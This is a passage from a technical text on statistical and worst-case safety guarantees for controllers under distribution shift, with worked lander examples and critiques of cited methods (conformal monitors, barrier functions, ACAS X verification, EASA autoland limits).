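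A tester who knows the failure rate in each wind can tighten the bounds. In the chi-squared formula, replacing $p(1-p)$ with the variance of those rates over A's winds lowers the bound from 11 to 3.4 percent. This bound is almost exact here because the shift from A to B mostly adds strong wind, in which this controller fails most often. In the total variation formula, multiplying $d$ by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates, 20 and 0.1 percent, lowers the bound from 30 to 6.4 percent. Both improvements require the failure rate in strong wind to be the same at both sites, and a reliable estimate of that rate requires more than the ten strong-wind runs in a typical test of 1,000 at A.

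### Why an additive bound fails for rare failures

Suppose engineers improve the lander until it fails in only 0.01 percent of runs at A. The likelihood-ratio bound for B falls to 0.15 percent and the chi-squared bound to 1.5 percent. The Kullback-Leibler bound falls only to 6.9 percent, because it shrinks roughly with the logarithm of the failure rate. The total variation bound stays at 30 percent.

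A total variation distance of 0.30 permits a distribution in which 30 percent of runs take place in conditions where the controller always fails, even if those conditions almost never occurred in testing. Improving $p$ does not rule this out. In the actual shift from A to B, more than half of those 30 percentage points go to moderate wind, where the controller fails in only 1 percent of runs, but the distance would be the same wherever they went. To support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability with this bound, a tester would need to know that the validation and deployment distributions differ in less than one run in a thousand.

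In return, total variation can handle conditions missing from the tests. If 2 percent of landings in service are in freezing rain and the tests included none, the other three distances are infinite and give no bound, while the total variation bound on the failure rate rises by only 2 percentage points.

### Disturbances just outside the tests

Suppose the test winds are spread evenly between 0 and 8 metres per second and the winds in service between 1 and 9. One service run in eight has a stronger wind than any test, so the likelihood ratio is infinite, and a bound based on total variation adds 12.5 percentage points to the failure rate. But most engineers would call this a small change, since the wind is only 1 metre per second stronger.

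The Wasserstein distance matches that intuition because it measures how far disturbances have to move. To calculate it, one pairs each test run with a deployment run so that the disturbances in each pair are as similar as possible. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the *average* difference within the pairs, and the type-infinity distance is the *largest* difference. Both are 1 metre per second in this example.

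To turn that distance into a failure rate, the tester needs to know how quickly the safety margin changes with the disturbance. Let $m(w)$ be the margin of a run with disturbance $w$, negative if the run is unsafe, and suppose that a change of one unit in $w$ changes the margin by at most $L$. The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. If every deployment disturbance lies within $\beta$ of its partner in the tests, the partner of an unsafe run must have had a margin of at most $L\beta$. Therefore

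$$q \le P_G\bigl(m(w) \le L\beta\bigr)$$

The tester can count near misses as failures. For example, Jiang and Yang's lander must touch down at a vertical speed of at most 0.15 in the simulator's units. Suppose that an extra metre per second of wind adds at most 0.02 to that speed, and that no other limit is at risk. If 299 test landings all stay below 0.13, the lander is at least 99 percent reliable, with 95 percent confidence, under every wind distribution within 1 metre per second of the test winds.

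The type-1 distance gives a weaker result, because an average change of 0.1 metres per second still allows the wind to be 10 metres per second stronger in one run in 100. Bounds on the failure rate then contain an additive term again, so they are as weak for rare failures as bounds based on total variation.

The guarantee now depends on $L$, which feedback can make very large or very small. Suppose the disturbances in two runs differ by 0.01 at each of 100 steps. If the control loop shrinks existing differences by 5 percent per step, the two vehicles end up at most 0.2 apart. If it enlarges them by 5 percent per step, they can end up 26 apart. Some faults, such as the missing lidar rays in the experiments of Ivanov and colleagues, have no useful $L$ because a small change in a reflective surface can turn a wide margin into a crash.

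Cleaveland and colleagues use a similar argument to bound margins instead of failure rates. They summarise the margins of many runs with a risk measure, such as the margin that all but the worst 5 percent of runs achieve, or the average margin within that worst 5 percent. They then look for a bound $\Delta$, the risk verification gap, on how much worse this measure can be for the real system than for the model. If the real vehicle's margin is never more than 15 centimetres smaller than the model's under matching disturbances, and 95 percent of model runs keep at least 40 centimetres from the wall, then 95 percent of real runs keep at least 25 centimetres from it.

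Cleaveland and colleagues derive $\Delta$ mathematically for systems with a known Lipschitz constant and for systems in which nearby trajectories stay close under similar inputs. For other systems, such as their model racing car and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, they estimate it from trajectories of both systems. Estimating it requires data from the real system, but the result is easy to interpret because an engineer can compare a gap in centimetres with the width of a corridor.

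### A safety filter that counts near misses

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, apply the near-miss rule while the vehicle is moving. Their safety filter lets a main controller drive for as long as it can, then hands over to a more cautious backup. At each check, the filter considers several moments for the handover. For each moment, it simulates several hundred or a thousand possible futures and counts those with a margin of at most $L\beta$. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, corrected for the number of moments considered, and chooses the latest moment with an acceptable bound.

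The filter needs samples of the noise but no formula for its distribution. For a simulated racing car, Cherenson and colleagues sampled the errors that a simple model of the car made on recorded laps. For a simulated F-16 flying through a canyon, they sampled errors in a model of the aerodynamic forces. Unlike the sampling method of Badings and colleagues, the filter allows the true distribution to differ from the sampled one by up to $\beta$.

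| Test, 50 runs each | Safe without the filter | Safe with the filter | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, Gaussian noise | 92% | 94% | 0.2% |
| Racing car, sampled errors | 76% | 92% | 1.7% |
| F-16 in a canyon | 40% | 88% | 3% |

The filter helped little under Gaussian noise, where the main controller already did well. The other two improvements reduced speed only slightly, although the F-16 also flew about 20 metres higher on average.

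These success rates do not confirm the formal guarantee. The F-16's filter was allowed a 5 percent failure rate, but 6 of 50 flights failed. If the true rate were 5 percent, six or more failures would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The guarantee covers each handover decision separately, and the risks of many decisions add up over a flight. It also requires a backup controller that has been proven safe in the model. Cherenson and colleagues designed the backups for the car and the F-16 by hand because they found suitable ones hard to build and verify. None of the main controllers was a neural network, though the filter would work with one.

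A simpler test, with a vehicle that steers around two obstacles, shows the cost of a larger radius:

| Radius $\beta$ | Safe runs out of 25 | Time to reach the goal | Share of time under the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 7.5 s | 21% |
| 0.05 | 24 | 7.5 s | 20% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 7.6 s | 21% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 10.1 s | 33% |

Cherenson and colleagues conclude that a larger radius improves safety, but the difference is a single run. The setting in the first row also appears in another of their experiments, where 22 of 25 runs were safe. The effect on speed is clearer, since the largest radius made the vehicle about a third slower. Lowering the permitted failure rate to 1 percent had an even stronger effect, as the backup was in control the whole time and the vehicle never reached its goal.

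### Conformal prediction with room for a shift

Ordinary conformal prediction requires the next run to come from the same distribution as the test runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) allows the next run to come from any distribution in an ambiguity set. STL (signal temporal logic) is a formal language for requirements such as "stay above 60 feet for the next 105 time steps". The method is for a monitor that predicts, during a run, whether the run will meet the requirement.

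A neural network predicts the rest of the run, and the monitor calculates the safety margin of that prediction. The prediction may overestimate the margin, so Zhao and colleagues measure the overestimate in each of $n$ calibration runs and subtract a high quantile of these errors from the predicted margin. If the result is still positive, the run will meet the requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$.

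An ambiguity set changes only the rank of the error. For a total variation distance of $d$, their formulas reduce to

$$\text{rank} = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta+d) \rceil$$

If the errors in service can exceed the limit up to $d$ more often than in calibration, the limit has to cover that much more of the calibration errors. When the rank exceeds $n$, the method gives no finite limit. A 95 percent guarantee therefore needs more and more calibration runs as the permitted shift approaches 5 percent:

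| Total variation distance allowed | Calibration runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.03 | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99 |
| 0.049 | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | No number is enough |

Sites A and B are much too far apart, at a distance of 0.30. The method also accepts the chi-squared divergence, and with it about 920 runs at A would give a finite limit for B. That limit would be the largest error among the 920 runs, so the monitor might raise many false alarms.

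Zhao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. They took one flight path and added independent Gaussian noise to the altitude at every time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 in the test. The monitor saw the flight up to step 100 and predicted the next five steps. The target was 80 percent coverage, meaning the true margin should be at or above the monitor's lower limit in 80 percent of flights. In 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration flights, only the robust version of their most direct method reached the target. By the formula, the robust version used the 1,885th smallest calibration error instead of the 1,601st.

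The estimated distance between the two distributions of prediction errors was 0.142. The total variation distance between the distributions of whole flights is much larger, about 0.74, and far above the 0.20 at which the guarantee disappears. Whole flights differ more because noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 is hard to distinguish from noise with a standard deviation of 3 in a single reading, but easy to distinguish over 106 readings. The method was usable only because the tester can measure the shift in the one number that the monitor depends on.

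In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm carried a small box past a human inspector and had to keep it below a speed limit near the inspector. The shift moved the range of the box's starting positions by 1 centimetre in each of two directions. Zhao and colleagues estimated distances of 0.051 and 0.076 for different versions of the monitor. Two of these versions bound the error at each point along the path, which helps to explain why a run may fail. Both exceeded the required 80 percent coverage. In the F-16 test, similar monitors had reached the target without any allowance for the shift because they were already cautious enough. A monitor can therefore pass under shifted conditions even if its guarantee does not account for the shift.

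### A bound on average cost

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* uses an ambiguity set when choosing the controller. PAC-Bayes theory gives a statistical guarantee for a controller drawn from a probability distribution $Q$ over controllers. Its bound is the average cost in the training runs plus a penalty for overfitting. The penalty grows as $Q$ moves away from a distribution the designer fixed before seeing the data, and shrinks as the number of runs increases.

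The 2026 paper adds a second penalty for distribution shift:

$$\text{average cost in service} \;\le\; \text{average cost in training} + \rho\,\bar L + \text{overfitting penalty}$$

Here $\rho$ is the type-1 Wasserstein radius and $\bar L$ is the average Lipschitz constant of the controllers in $Q$. If disturbances change by $\rho$ on average and each unit of change adds at most $L$ to the cost, the average cost cannot rise by more than $\rho L$. For linear systems, $L$ is the largest factor by which the control loop can amplify a disturbance, and it can be computed directly.

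Earlier PAC-Bayes work on robots used f-divergences, the family that includes total variation, chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler. According to the 2026 paper, the penalty in that work was the same constant for every controller. A Wasserstein penalty gives the designer a reason to prefer controllers that amplify disturbances less. However, more training data does not reduce this penalty, because more runs from the training distribution provide no information about the shift.

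The paper's numerical example is a simple linear system with a position and a velocity, controlled for ten steps. Each disturbance history consists of 22 Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the radius is 0.08. The test shifted the average disturbance by an amount within that radius. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low at every training set size, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower average cost under the shifted disturbances.

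A radius of 0.08 is large in this example, since a typical disturbance history has a length of $0.02\sqrt{22}$, or about 0.094. A shift of that size, spread evenly over all 22 numbers, moves each average by 0.85 standard deviations, which is like adding a steady wind. The bound held, which is impressive, but the test favored the method because the shift was chosen to stay inside the set.

The bound also limits average cost, whereas a reliability claim is about how often failures occur. Markov's inequality can convert one into the other, but only crudely. If the average cost is at most 0.5 and every unsafe run has a cost of at least 10, at most 5 percent of runs are unsafe. Showing 99.9 percent reliability this way would require an average cost no more than a thousandth of the lowest cost of an unsafe run. The example uses linear controllers, so applying the method to a neural network would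 also require a useful limit on the network's $L$.

### A controller that keeps the shift small

So far, the controller has had to tolerate a radius set by its surroundings, but a controller can also reduce the shift by cancelling the effects of an inaccurate model. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) combines such a controller with a planner that uses ambiguity sets. The planner repeatedly chooses a path for the next 25 steps that keeps the probability of collision at or below 5 percent at each step, for every distribution in the set.

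The set has to cover errors in both the vehicle's position and the obstacles' positions. The planner can sample the obstacles with its sensors, but it cannot sample the distribution of the vehicle's own state, because the single vehicle is in only one state at a time. Hakobyan and colleagues solve this with L1 adaptive control, a method that had earlier flown on a NASA test aircraft and a Learjet. Every millisecond, the adaptive controller compares the measured state with the state that the model predicted. It treats the difference as the effect of an unknown force, smooths its estimate of that force with a filter and subtracts the result from the command. The vehicle's state distribution then provably stays within a fixed Wasserstein radius of the model's.

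A simulated robot followed four paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs per path for each method. The table gives the percentage of failed runs, including collisions, numerical breakdowns and cases where the planner found no acceptable path.

| Path | Accurate model, ordinary controller | Inaccurate model, ordinary controller | Inaccurate model, adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 0% | 24% | 0% |
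| Circle | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 2% | 44% | 1% |

The adaptive controller failed once on the spiral, although Hakobyan and colleagues write that it eliminated failures on all four paths. The improvement is still far too large to be chance. The adaptive controller's tracking cost was only 7 to 20 percent higher than that of the ordinary controller with an accurate model.

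The formal guarantee covers less than these results suggest. It applies to each planning step separately, so it permits a 5 percent collision risk at every step, and it no longer holds if the planner finds no acceptable path. The planner also estimated the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes from 40 samples, so it averaged only two. The formula for the obstacles' radius assumes tails even thinner than a Gaussian's, although the simulated obstacles moved with Gaussian noise. After calculating the radii from the theory, the researchers tuned them to balance caution and performance, so the radii in the experiments may be smaller than the theory requires.

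The adaptive controller can cancel only disturbances that act through the same channels as its commands, such as a push that extra thrust can oppose. The theorem does not limit the size of the total command, so a vehicle with little spare thrust, such as Huang's 27-gram drone, could not rely on this guarantee in strong gusts.

### Where does the radius come from?

The main objection to all these methods is that the radius is a guess, because a tester who doesn't know the deployment distribution usually doesn't know its distance from the validation distribution either. In the experiments above, the researchers mostly avoided this problem by creating the shift themselves or measuring it with data from both distributions. Both Cherenson and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the radius as a tuning parameter in practice. Tuning may produce a good controller, but a probability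 that depends on a tuned radius doesn't measure the controller's reliability.

A tester could estimate the radius from field data. Zhao and colleagues did this to check their method, using 800 runs of the robot arm from each distribution. But a tester with 800 runs from the deployment distribution could apply ordinary conformal prediction to them directly, without an ambiguity set. Their estimate also has no margin for sampling error, so the true distance may be larger.

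Wasserstein distances are particularly hard to estimate for distributions over many variables. In the formula that Hakobyan and colleagues use, with a type-2 distance and plenty of data, halving the radius multiplies the number of samples needed by four for an obstacle with two coordinates and by about 2,000 for a disturbance history of 22 numbers. Field data are more useful for estimating simple summaries, such as the share of flights in strong wind or the prediction error of a monitor.

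Shifts measured at earlier deployments can help bound the shift at a new one. For example, an operator may have measured the shift between the simulator and each of 19 earlier sites. If nothing distinguishes the new site from those 19, its shift is no larger than the largest of theirs with 95 percent probability, by the same symmetry argument as in conformal prediction. The argument does not hold if the operator started with the easy sites and is now moving to a difficult one.

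When some data from the new site exist, it is usually better to reweight first and build the ambiguity set around the result. Suppose weather records show strong wind on 15 of 100 representative days at site B. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of days with strong wind is about 9 to 24 percent. If strong wind made up 23.5 percent of runs, the upper end of that interval, and replaced calm air, the lander would fail in 5.1 percent of runs. That is lower than any of the four original bounds for B, because the set only has to cover the remaining uncertainty about B instead of the whole difference between the two sites.

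One can also report the largest radius at which the guarantee holds, instead of choosing a radius in advance. The lander fails in 0.47 percent of runs at A, so it stays at least 99 percent safe as long as no condition becomes more than 2.1 times as common. For the same requirement, the limit is 0.0053 in total variation distance, 0.006 in chi-squared divergence and 0.0023 in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Few people could judge whether a site satisfies the last two limits, but an operator can compare a factor of 2.1 with local weather records.

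The tester should calculate the surviving radius from an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 47 failures in 10,000 runs, that bound is 0.62 percent, and the permitted factor drops to 1.6. The report must also state which conditions the factor refers to. If it refers only to wind speed, the guarantee does not cover sharper gusts at the same speed. An operator at site B could then see that strong wind is 15 times as common there as in the tests, and that the 99 percent claim does not apply.

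## Do worst-case proofs avoid the choice of distribution?

A guarantee for a family of distributions still needs an estimate of how much more common strong wind could become. An engineer can drop that estimate by proving that the controller is safe in *every* wind up to a limit. The proof then holds regardless of how often gusts within the limit occur or in what order. But if real gusts can exceed the limit, the vehicle's reliability again depends on how often they do.

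### How a proof covers every run at once

Suppose a vehicle follows a straight line. At each step, its controller removes 20 percent of the sideways offset $x$, and a gust adds a push $w$ of up to 10 centimetres in either direction. In metres:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1$$

Reachability analysis computes every state the vehicle could be in at each step. If the vehicle starts on the line, its offset can be at most 10 centimetres after one step, 18 after two and 24.4 after three. This maximum grows more slowly with each step and never exceeds 50 centimetres, because at that offset the controller removes as much as the largest gust can add.

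A vehicle that starts within 50 centimetres of the line therefore stays within 50 centimetres of it. Control engineers call such a range an invariant set. Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, call it a robust invariant set if the system always stays inside under every disturbance within a stated bound.

With a neural network in the loop, the exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute. Verification tools enclose it in simpler shapes, such as boxes, which also contain some states that the vehicle cannot reach. If the boxes stay clear of the wall, so does the vehicle. If a box touches the wall, the controller may be unsafe or the box may be too large. Smaller boxes contain fewer unreachable states but take more computation.

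A controller that checks only the next step can enter an allowed state from which it can't avoid a later violation. In an example by Modares and colleagues, a cart must keep its position between −1 and 1, and the controller can change its speed by at most 0.5 per step. The cart is at 0.5 and moving at 0.4 per step. If the controller does nothing, the cart reaches 0.9, which is still allowed, but on the following step it reaches 1.3 whatever the controller does. If the controller brakes by 0.4 at the start, the cart stops at 0.9 and can stay there. An invariant set contains only states from which the controller can keep the cart safe indefinitely.

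A barrier function describes such a set with a single number. The function $h$ is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and the controller has to ensure that

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge \alpha\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, $h$ can shrink by at most 10 percent per step, so it may approach zero but never becomes negative. A safety filter can enforce this condition by changing each of the learned controller's commands as little as necessary.

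For the vehicle on the line, the proof covers independent gusts, long lulls followed by bursts, a steady crosswind, and even gusts that depend on the vehicle's position. To estimate reliability, a tester would need to know how often each of these patterns occurs.

### Bounds, models and starting states

Suppose the same vehicle drives along a corridor with walls 1 metre to either side of the line. The proof holds for pushes of up to 20 centimetres. At 21 centimetres, a steady wind eventually pushes the vehicle into the wall. The result also depends on the model. If worn motors let the controller remove only 10 percent of the offset per step, the largest permissible push falls from 20 centimetres to 10. The proof also covers only the starting states that the engineer included. For the racing car of Ivanov and colleagues, these lay in a strip 20 centimetres wide.

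The multicopter study by Tsai and colleagues shows how much a certificate can leave out. For each of the 81 controllers in the certified set, the paper proves that the shared Lyapunov function $V$ satisfies

$$\dot V \le -a\,\|z\|^2 + b\,\|r^{(4)}\|^2$$

Here $z$ contains the errors in following the planned path, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, and $r^{(4)}$ is the fourth derivative of the planned position, a measure of how abruptly the plan changes. When the errors are large, the first term outweighs the second and $V$ falls, so the states with $V$ below a certain level form an invariant set.

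The only outside influence in this inequality is the planned path, which the operator chooses; the inequality does not include wind or sensor noise. Tsai and colleagues also state that the proof does not cover model errors, saturated motors or delay. In the 700 simulated runs from inside the certified region, the motors never reached their limits and the tilt stayed below about 36 degrees. This supports the assumptions for those runs but doesn't prove them for the whole region.

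A small certified set can also be due more to the method of proof than to the controller. Many methods replace the nonlinear part of a system with a single worst-case bound. Modares and colleagues keep more of the nonlinear part's shape in the calculation, and certify sets up to 4.1 times larger than those certified by a method based on a Lipschitz bound. Their method learns the controller from data without requiring all the coefficients of the system, but someone still has to supply the bound on the disturbance.

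### When disturbances have no limit

A Gaussian disturbance has no largest value, so any bound will sometimes fail. Suppose each step stays inside the bound with probability 0.9999, independently of the others. The chance that a run of 10,000 steps stays inside throughout is

$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

At 30 steps per second, a run of about 10,000 steps lasts about five and a half minutes. In 63 percent of these runs, at least one disturbance exceeds the bound, and the proof no longer applies. For 99 percent of runs to stay within the bound, the chance of exceeding it must fall to about one in a million per step.

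The required width of the bound then depends on the tails of the distribution. The table gives this width in standard deviations for the distributions compared earlier. The last row uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance.

| Shape of the disturbance | Bound that 37% of runs respect | Bound that 99% of runs respect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.9 | 4.9 |
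| Laplace | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 16 | 75 |
| Any shape | 100 | about 1,000 |

The engineer no longer needs to know how often ordinary gusts occur, but choosing the bound requires knowing about gusts so rare that few records contain any. Going from 37 to 99 percent requires a bound only a quarter wider for a Gaussian, but more than four times as wide for Student's t. Few vehicles would have the control authority to withstand gusts that large.

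The figure of 37 percent also depends on exceedances being independent from step to step. Other patterns with the same frequency per step give different results. If exceedances come in bursts of 100 steps, with one burst per million steps on average, about 99 percent of runs contain none. If they come exactly once every 10,000 steps, every run contains one.

The line-following vehicle can avoid a crash even when a push exceeds the bound assumed in the proof. Suppose the pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.6 centimetres, so that each push stays within the 10-centimetre bound with probability 0.9999. A push of 15 centimetres exceeds the bound, but it moves a vehicle that is 10 centimetres off the line to only 23 centimetres off. If the pushes are independent, 63 percent of 10,000-step runs violate the proof's assumption, but the chance that the vehicle goes more than 50 centimetres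 off the line during a run is less than one in 10²⁵.

That tiny probability depends on the gusts being independent. Suppose instead that one push is drawn at the start of the run and repeated at every step. The distribution of the push at any single step is the same, but the offset now settles at five times the push, and the vehicle goes beyond 50 centimetres in about one run in 10,000. The 50-centimetre limit, which looks far too cautious for independent gusts, is therefore right for a steady wind. An engineer who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

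### Barrier functions with a stated probability

Under unbounded disturbances, a system will eventually leave its safe set with certainty, as Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, point out. They therefore seek safety for a limited time. Their controller has to satisfy the barrier condition at each step with probability at least $1-\delta$, which keeps the system safe for $H$ steps with probability at least

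$$(1-\delta)^H$$

This assumes that the disturbance has the same distribution at every step, whatever happened before.

To satisfy the condition, the controller needs some information about the disturbance. One version uses only the mean and variance, and requires the expected value of $h$ at the next step to exceed the minimum by $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations. This margin is 3 standard deviations for $\delta$ = 10 percent, but about 1,000 for one in a million. Another version uses samples of the disturbance. Mestres and colleagues needed 113 samples for $\delta$ = 10 percent. By the same sample-size formula, 99 percent safety over 10,000 steps, with 95 percent confidence for the whole run, would take about 26 million samples.

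In simulations by Mestres and colleagues, a four-legged robot walked 20 steps along a corridor 1 metre wide while Gaussian noise pushed it sideways. With $\delta$ = 10 percent, the guarantee allows up to 88 percent of runs to fail. Far fewer failed, and they attribute the gap partly to treating each step separately. The guarantee's caution also meant that the version relying on the mean and an upper limit on $h$ could no longer find a permissible command once the noise reached a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The version based on 113 samples could handle noise up to about seven times as large.

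A real robot also crossed a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. Without a filter, or with one that ignored disturbances, it consistently slid out of the safe area. With a filter based on 5,000 recorded steps, it stayed inside in four of five runs, which shows with 95 percent confidence that its reliability is at least 34 percent. The recorded steps came from the same ramp, so the filter was based on data that included the disturbances in the test.

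### Finding the margin while the vehicle runs

An engineer who cannot state a bound in advance might estimate one while the vehicle runs. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a safety filter that predicts the next value of $h$ from a model and subtracts a margin for the model's errors. At first the filter uses a large margin that the engineer already knows to be safe. After each step, it records how far the real value of $h$ fell below the prediction and uses these shortfalls to test whether a smaller margin would be enough.

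The test works like the bets described earlier for checking a success rate after every run. For each candidate margin, the filter runs a bet against the claim that the shortfall exceeds the margin at least, say, 10 percent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the stake grows by 5 percent after each step where the shortfall stays within the margin and falls by 45 percent after each step where it doesn't. After 62 steps in a row within the margin, the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, and the filter certifies the margin with 95 percent confidence.

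This method doesn't require independent steps or a fixed distribution. However, the certificate shows only that the risk was below 10 percent at some moment during the test. For the filter to use the margin now, the engineer has to supply a limit on how much the risk can have grown since then, as the vehicle moves to new places and the disturbances change.

In simulations of a robot in a maze, the benefit depended almost entirely on how tight this limit was. With a simple limit that was the same for all margins, the robot used 97 percent of the original margin on average and finished no sooner than before, in 54.4 seconds. With a limit that accounted for the shapes of nearby obstacles, it used 52 percent and finished in 51.3 seconds. Both limits relied on a bound on how much the disturbances could drift, which the researchers knew because they had written the simulation.

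The maze experiments allowed a 30 percent risk of an exceedance at each step. None of the 200 runs in either version went above that limit. A competing method, which controls only the average frequency of exceedances over time, went above it at some point in up to 65.5 percent of runs, while using almost the same margin as the better version.

A limit of 30 percent per step gives almost no guarantee for a whole run. With the paper's settings, its bound on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100 percent within five steps of when a smaller margin can first be used. An exceedance means that the model's prediction was off by more than the margin, which, as Trakas and colleagues note, need not take the robot out of the safe set. The method is therefore better suited to reducing unnecessary caution than to proving that a mission will be safe.

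### Aircraft that might turn the wrong way

A yes-or-no proof is of little use for systems in which a bad enough sequence of events can always cause a collision. If two aircraft may accelerate freely, for example, the pilots can always collide on purpose. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian et al., 2021) therefore combines a worst-case analysis of the controller with probabilities for the aircraft's movements.

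Their networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. They are loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that look up their advice in a large table. A network can replace such a table using about a thousandth of the storage. The networks are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

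Katz and colleagues divided the possible situations into small cells and used a verification tool to find every piece of advice that the networks could give in each cell. They then worked backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass each other. The bound on the collision probability from cell $c$ is

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c}\; \sum_i p_i\, \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c')$$

Here $A_c$ is the set of all advice possible in the cell, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th combination of accelerations, and $C_i$ is the set of cells that combination could lead to. The two maxima are worst cases, and the $p_i$ are assumed frequencies.

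In a simplified version of the problem, with the other aircraft descending at a fixed speed, the worst cases at first produced a useless bound of 100 percent on the collision probability. The bound fell to 2.7 percent after the researchers split the critical cells until there were 35 times as many. The networks were the same, so all of the improvement came from the finer analysis. For the full problem, they proved a bound of 6.05 percent from any situation 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. That computation took about ten days. The method also exposed an error in how they had generated the networks.

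The bound holds only if the aircraft accelerate as the model assumes. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all each second, with equal probability. The pilot who receives the advice responds one second late, and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. The model may understate how often pilots keep making the same mistake, although Katz and colleagues consider it conservative and a 20 percent error rate does seem high. It draws a new response every second, so the chance that the pilot gets it wrong for five seconds in a row is only 0.03 percent. If pilots who misunderstand the advice go on misunderstanding it, the chance could be close to 20 percent.

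Small errors in the frequencies can also compound over 40 seconds. If each combination of accelerations could be up to 5 percent more likely than assumed, a 40-second sequence could be up to $1.05^{40}$, or about 7, times as likely. Multiplying the 6.05 percent by this factor gives a bound of about 43 percent. Repeating the calculation with the new probabilities would probably give a much lower bound, but would take about ten more days.

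### First the region, then its probability

Engineers can avoid repeating the analysis if they keep the two parts separate. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, propose a way to do this for uncertain parameters such as mass or motor strength. Start from the nominal values and expand a region around them until it first touches a combination of values at which the controller violates a requirement. If $\bar p$ stands for the nominal values, the distance to that combination is

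$$\rho = \min_p\,\bigl\{\, \|p-\bar p\| \;:\; \text{the controller violates a requirement at } p \,\bigr\}$$

NASA's researchers call $\rho$ the parametric safety margin. The region can be a sphere, or a box whose proportions reflect how uncertain each parameter is. An optimisation algorithm searches for the nearest failure directly, so unlike random simulation, it doesn't take longer when failures are rare.

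The control loop with delay from earlier is stable only if the strength of the correction times the delay is below 1.57. At the nominal values, this product is 0.8. If both quantities can vary by the same percentage, the loop stays stable for variations of up to about 40 percent, since $0.8 \times 1.4 \times 1.4$ is just under 1.57. The calculation does not depend on how likely any value is.

If someone later proposes a distribution, the probability of instability is at most the probability of falling outside the box. The table compares this bound with the actual probability of instability for four proposed distributions.

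| Proposed variation in strength and delay | Bound from the box | Actual chance of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform within 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10%, independent | 0.012% | Below 0.000001% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 15%, independent | 1.5% | 0.007% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 15%, always equal | 0.75% | 0.37% |

For the third proposal, the bound is about 200 times too high because it counts every point outside the box as a failure, including those where the delay is unusually short. An engineer who needs 99.9 percent reliability would reject this controller based on the bound, although its actual reliability is 99.993 percent. But if the engineer relies on the calculation for independent parameters when temperature makes both quantities rise and fall together, the failure rate is about 50 times higher than calculated, and the controller misses the requirement.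 An overcautious bound leads the engineer to reject an acceptable controller or give up some performance, but the engineer can see what is lost. A wrong assumption about frequencies or dependence can lead the engineer to accept an unsafe controller, with nothing in the analysis to reveal the mistake.

The method assumes that the parameters stay constant during a run, so it suits a drone's mass better than gusts. The search can also miss the nearest failure and settle on a more distant one, which makes the region too large and leaves undetected failures inside it. Crespo and colleagues suggest testing sample points inside the region as a safeguard, but acknowledge that this gives no absolute guarantee.

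The same separation works for any set of conditions that a proof covers. Suppose engineers prove that a new lander is safe in all calm and moderate winds. The proof guarantees at least 99 percent reliability at sheltered site A, where 1 percent of landings are in strong wind, but only 85 percent at exposed site B, where 15 percent are. The engineers can then use their test runs for strong winds, which the proof does not cover. After 299 runs without a failure in winds drawn from B's strong winds, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that the lander fails in at most 1 percent of such landings, or 0.15 percent of all landings at B. With the proof, they would not need to know how often calm winds occur relative to moderate ones, but the 0.15 percent would still depend on the share of strong wind and on the accuracy of the lander's model.

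## Who fixes the distribution in certification, and how is it checked in service?

A proof doesn't show how often conditions it doesn't cover will occur. For automatic landing of airliners, aviation authorities help manufacturers answer that question by publishing wind models. They also limit how often a landing may go wrong when wind, weight and other conditions vary as expected. EASA sets another limit for landings with one condition at its worst, which protects against some errors in the expected distribution.

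### An average limit and a worst-case limit

Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the manufacturer has to consider at least the aircraft's configuration, weight and centre of gravity, the wind, the guidance signals from the ground, and tolerances in the landing system. Touchdowns outside the limits must be improbable when all these vary according to their expected distributions. They must also be improbable when one variable is at its most critical value and the others vary as expected. EASA accepts these probabilities per landing:

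| Event | All variables vary as expected | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
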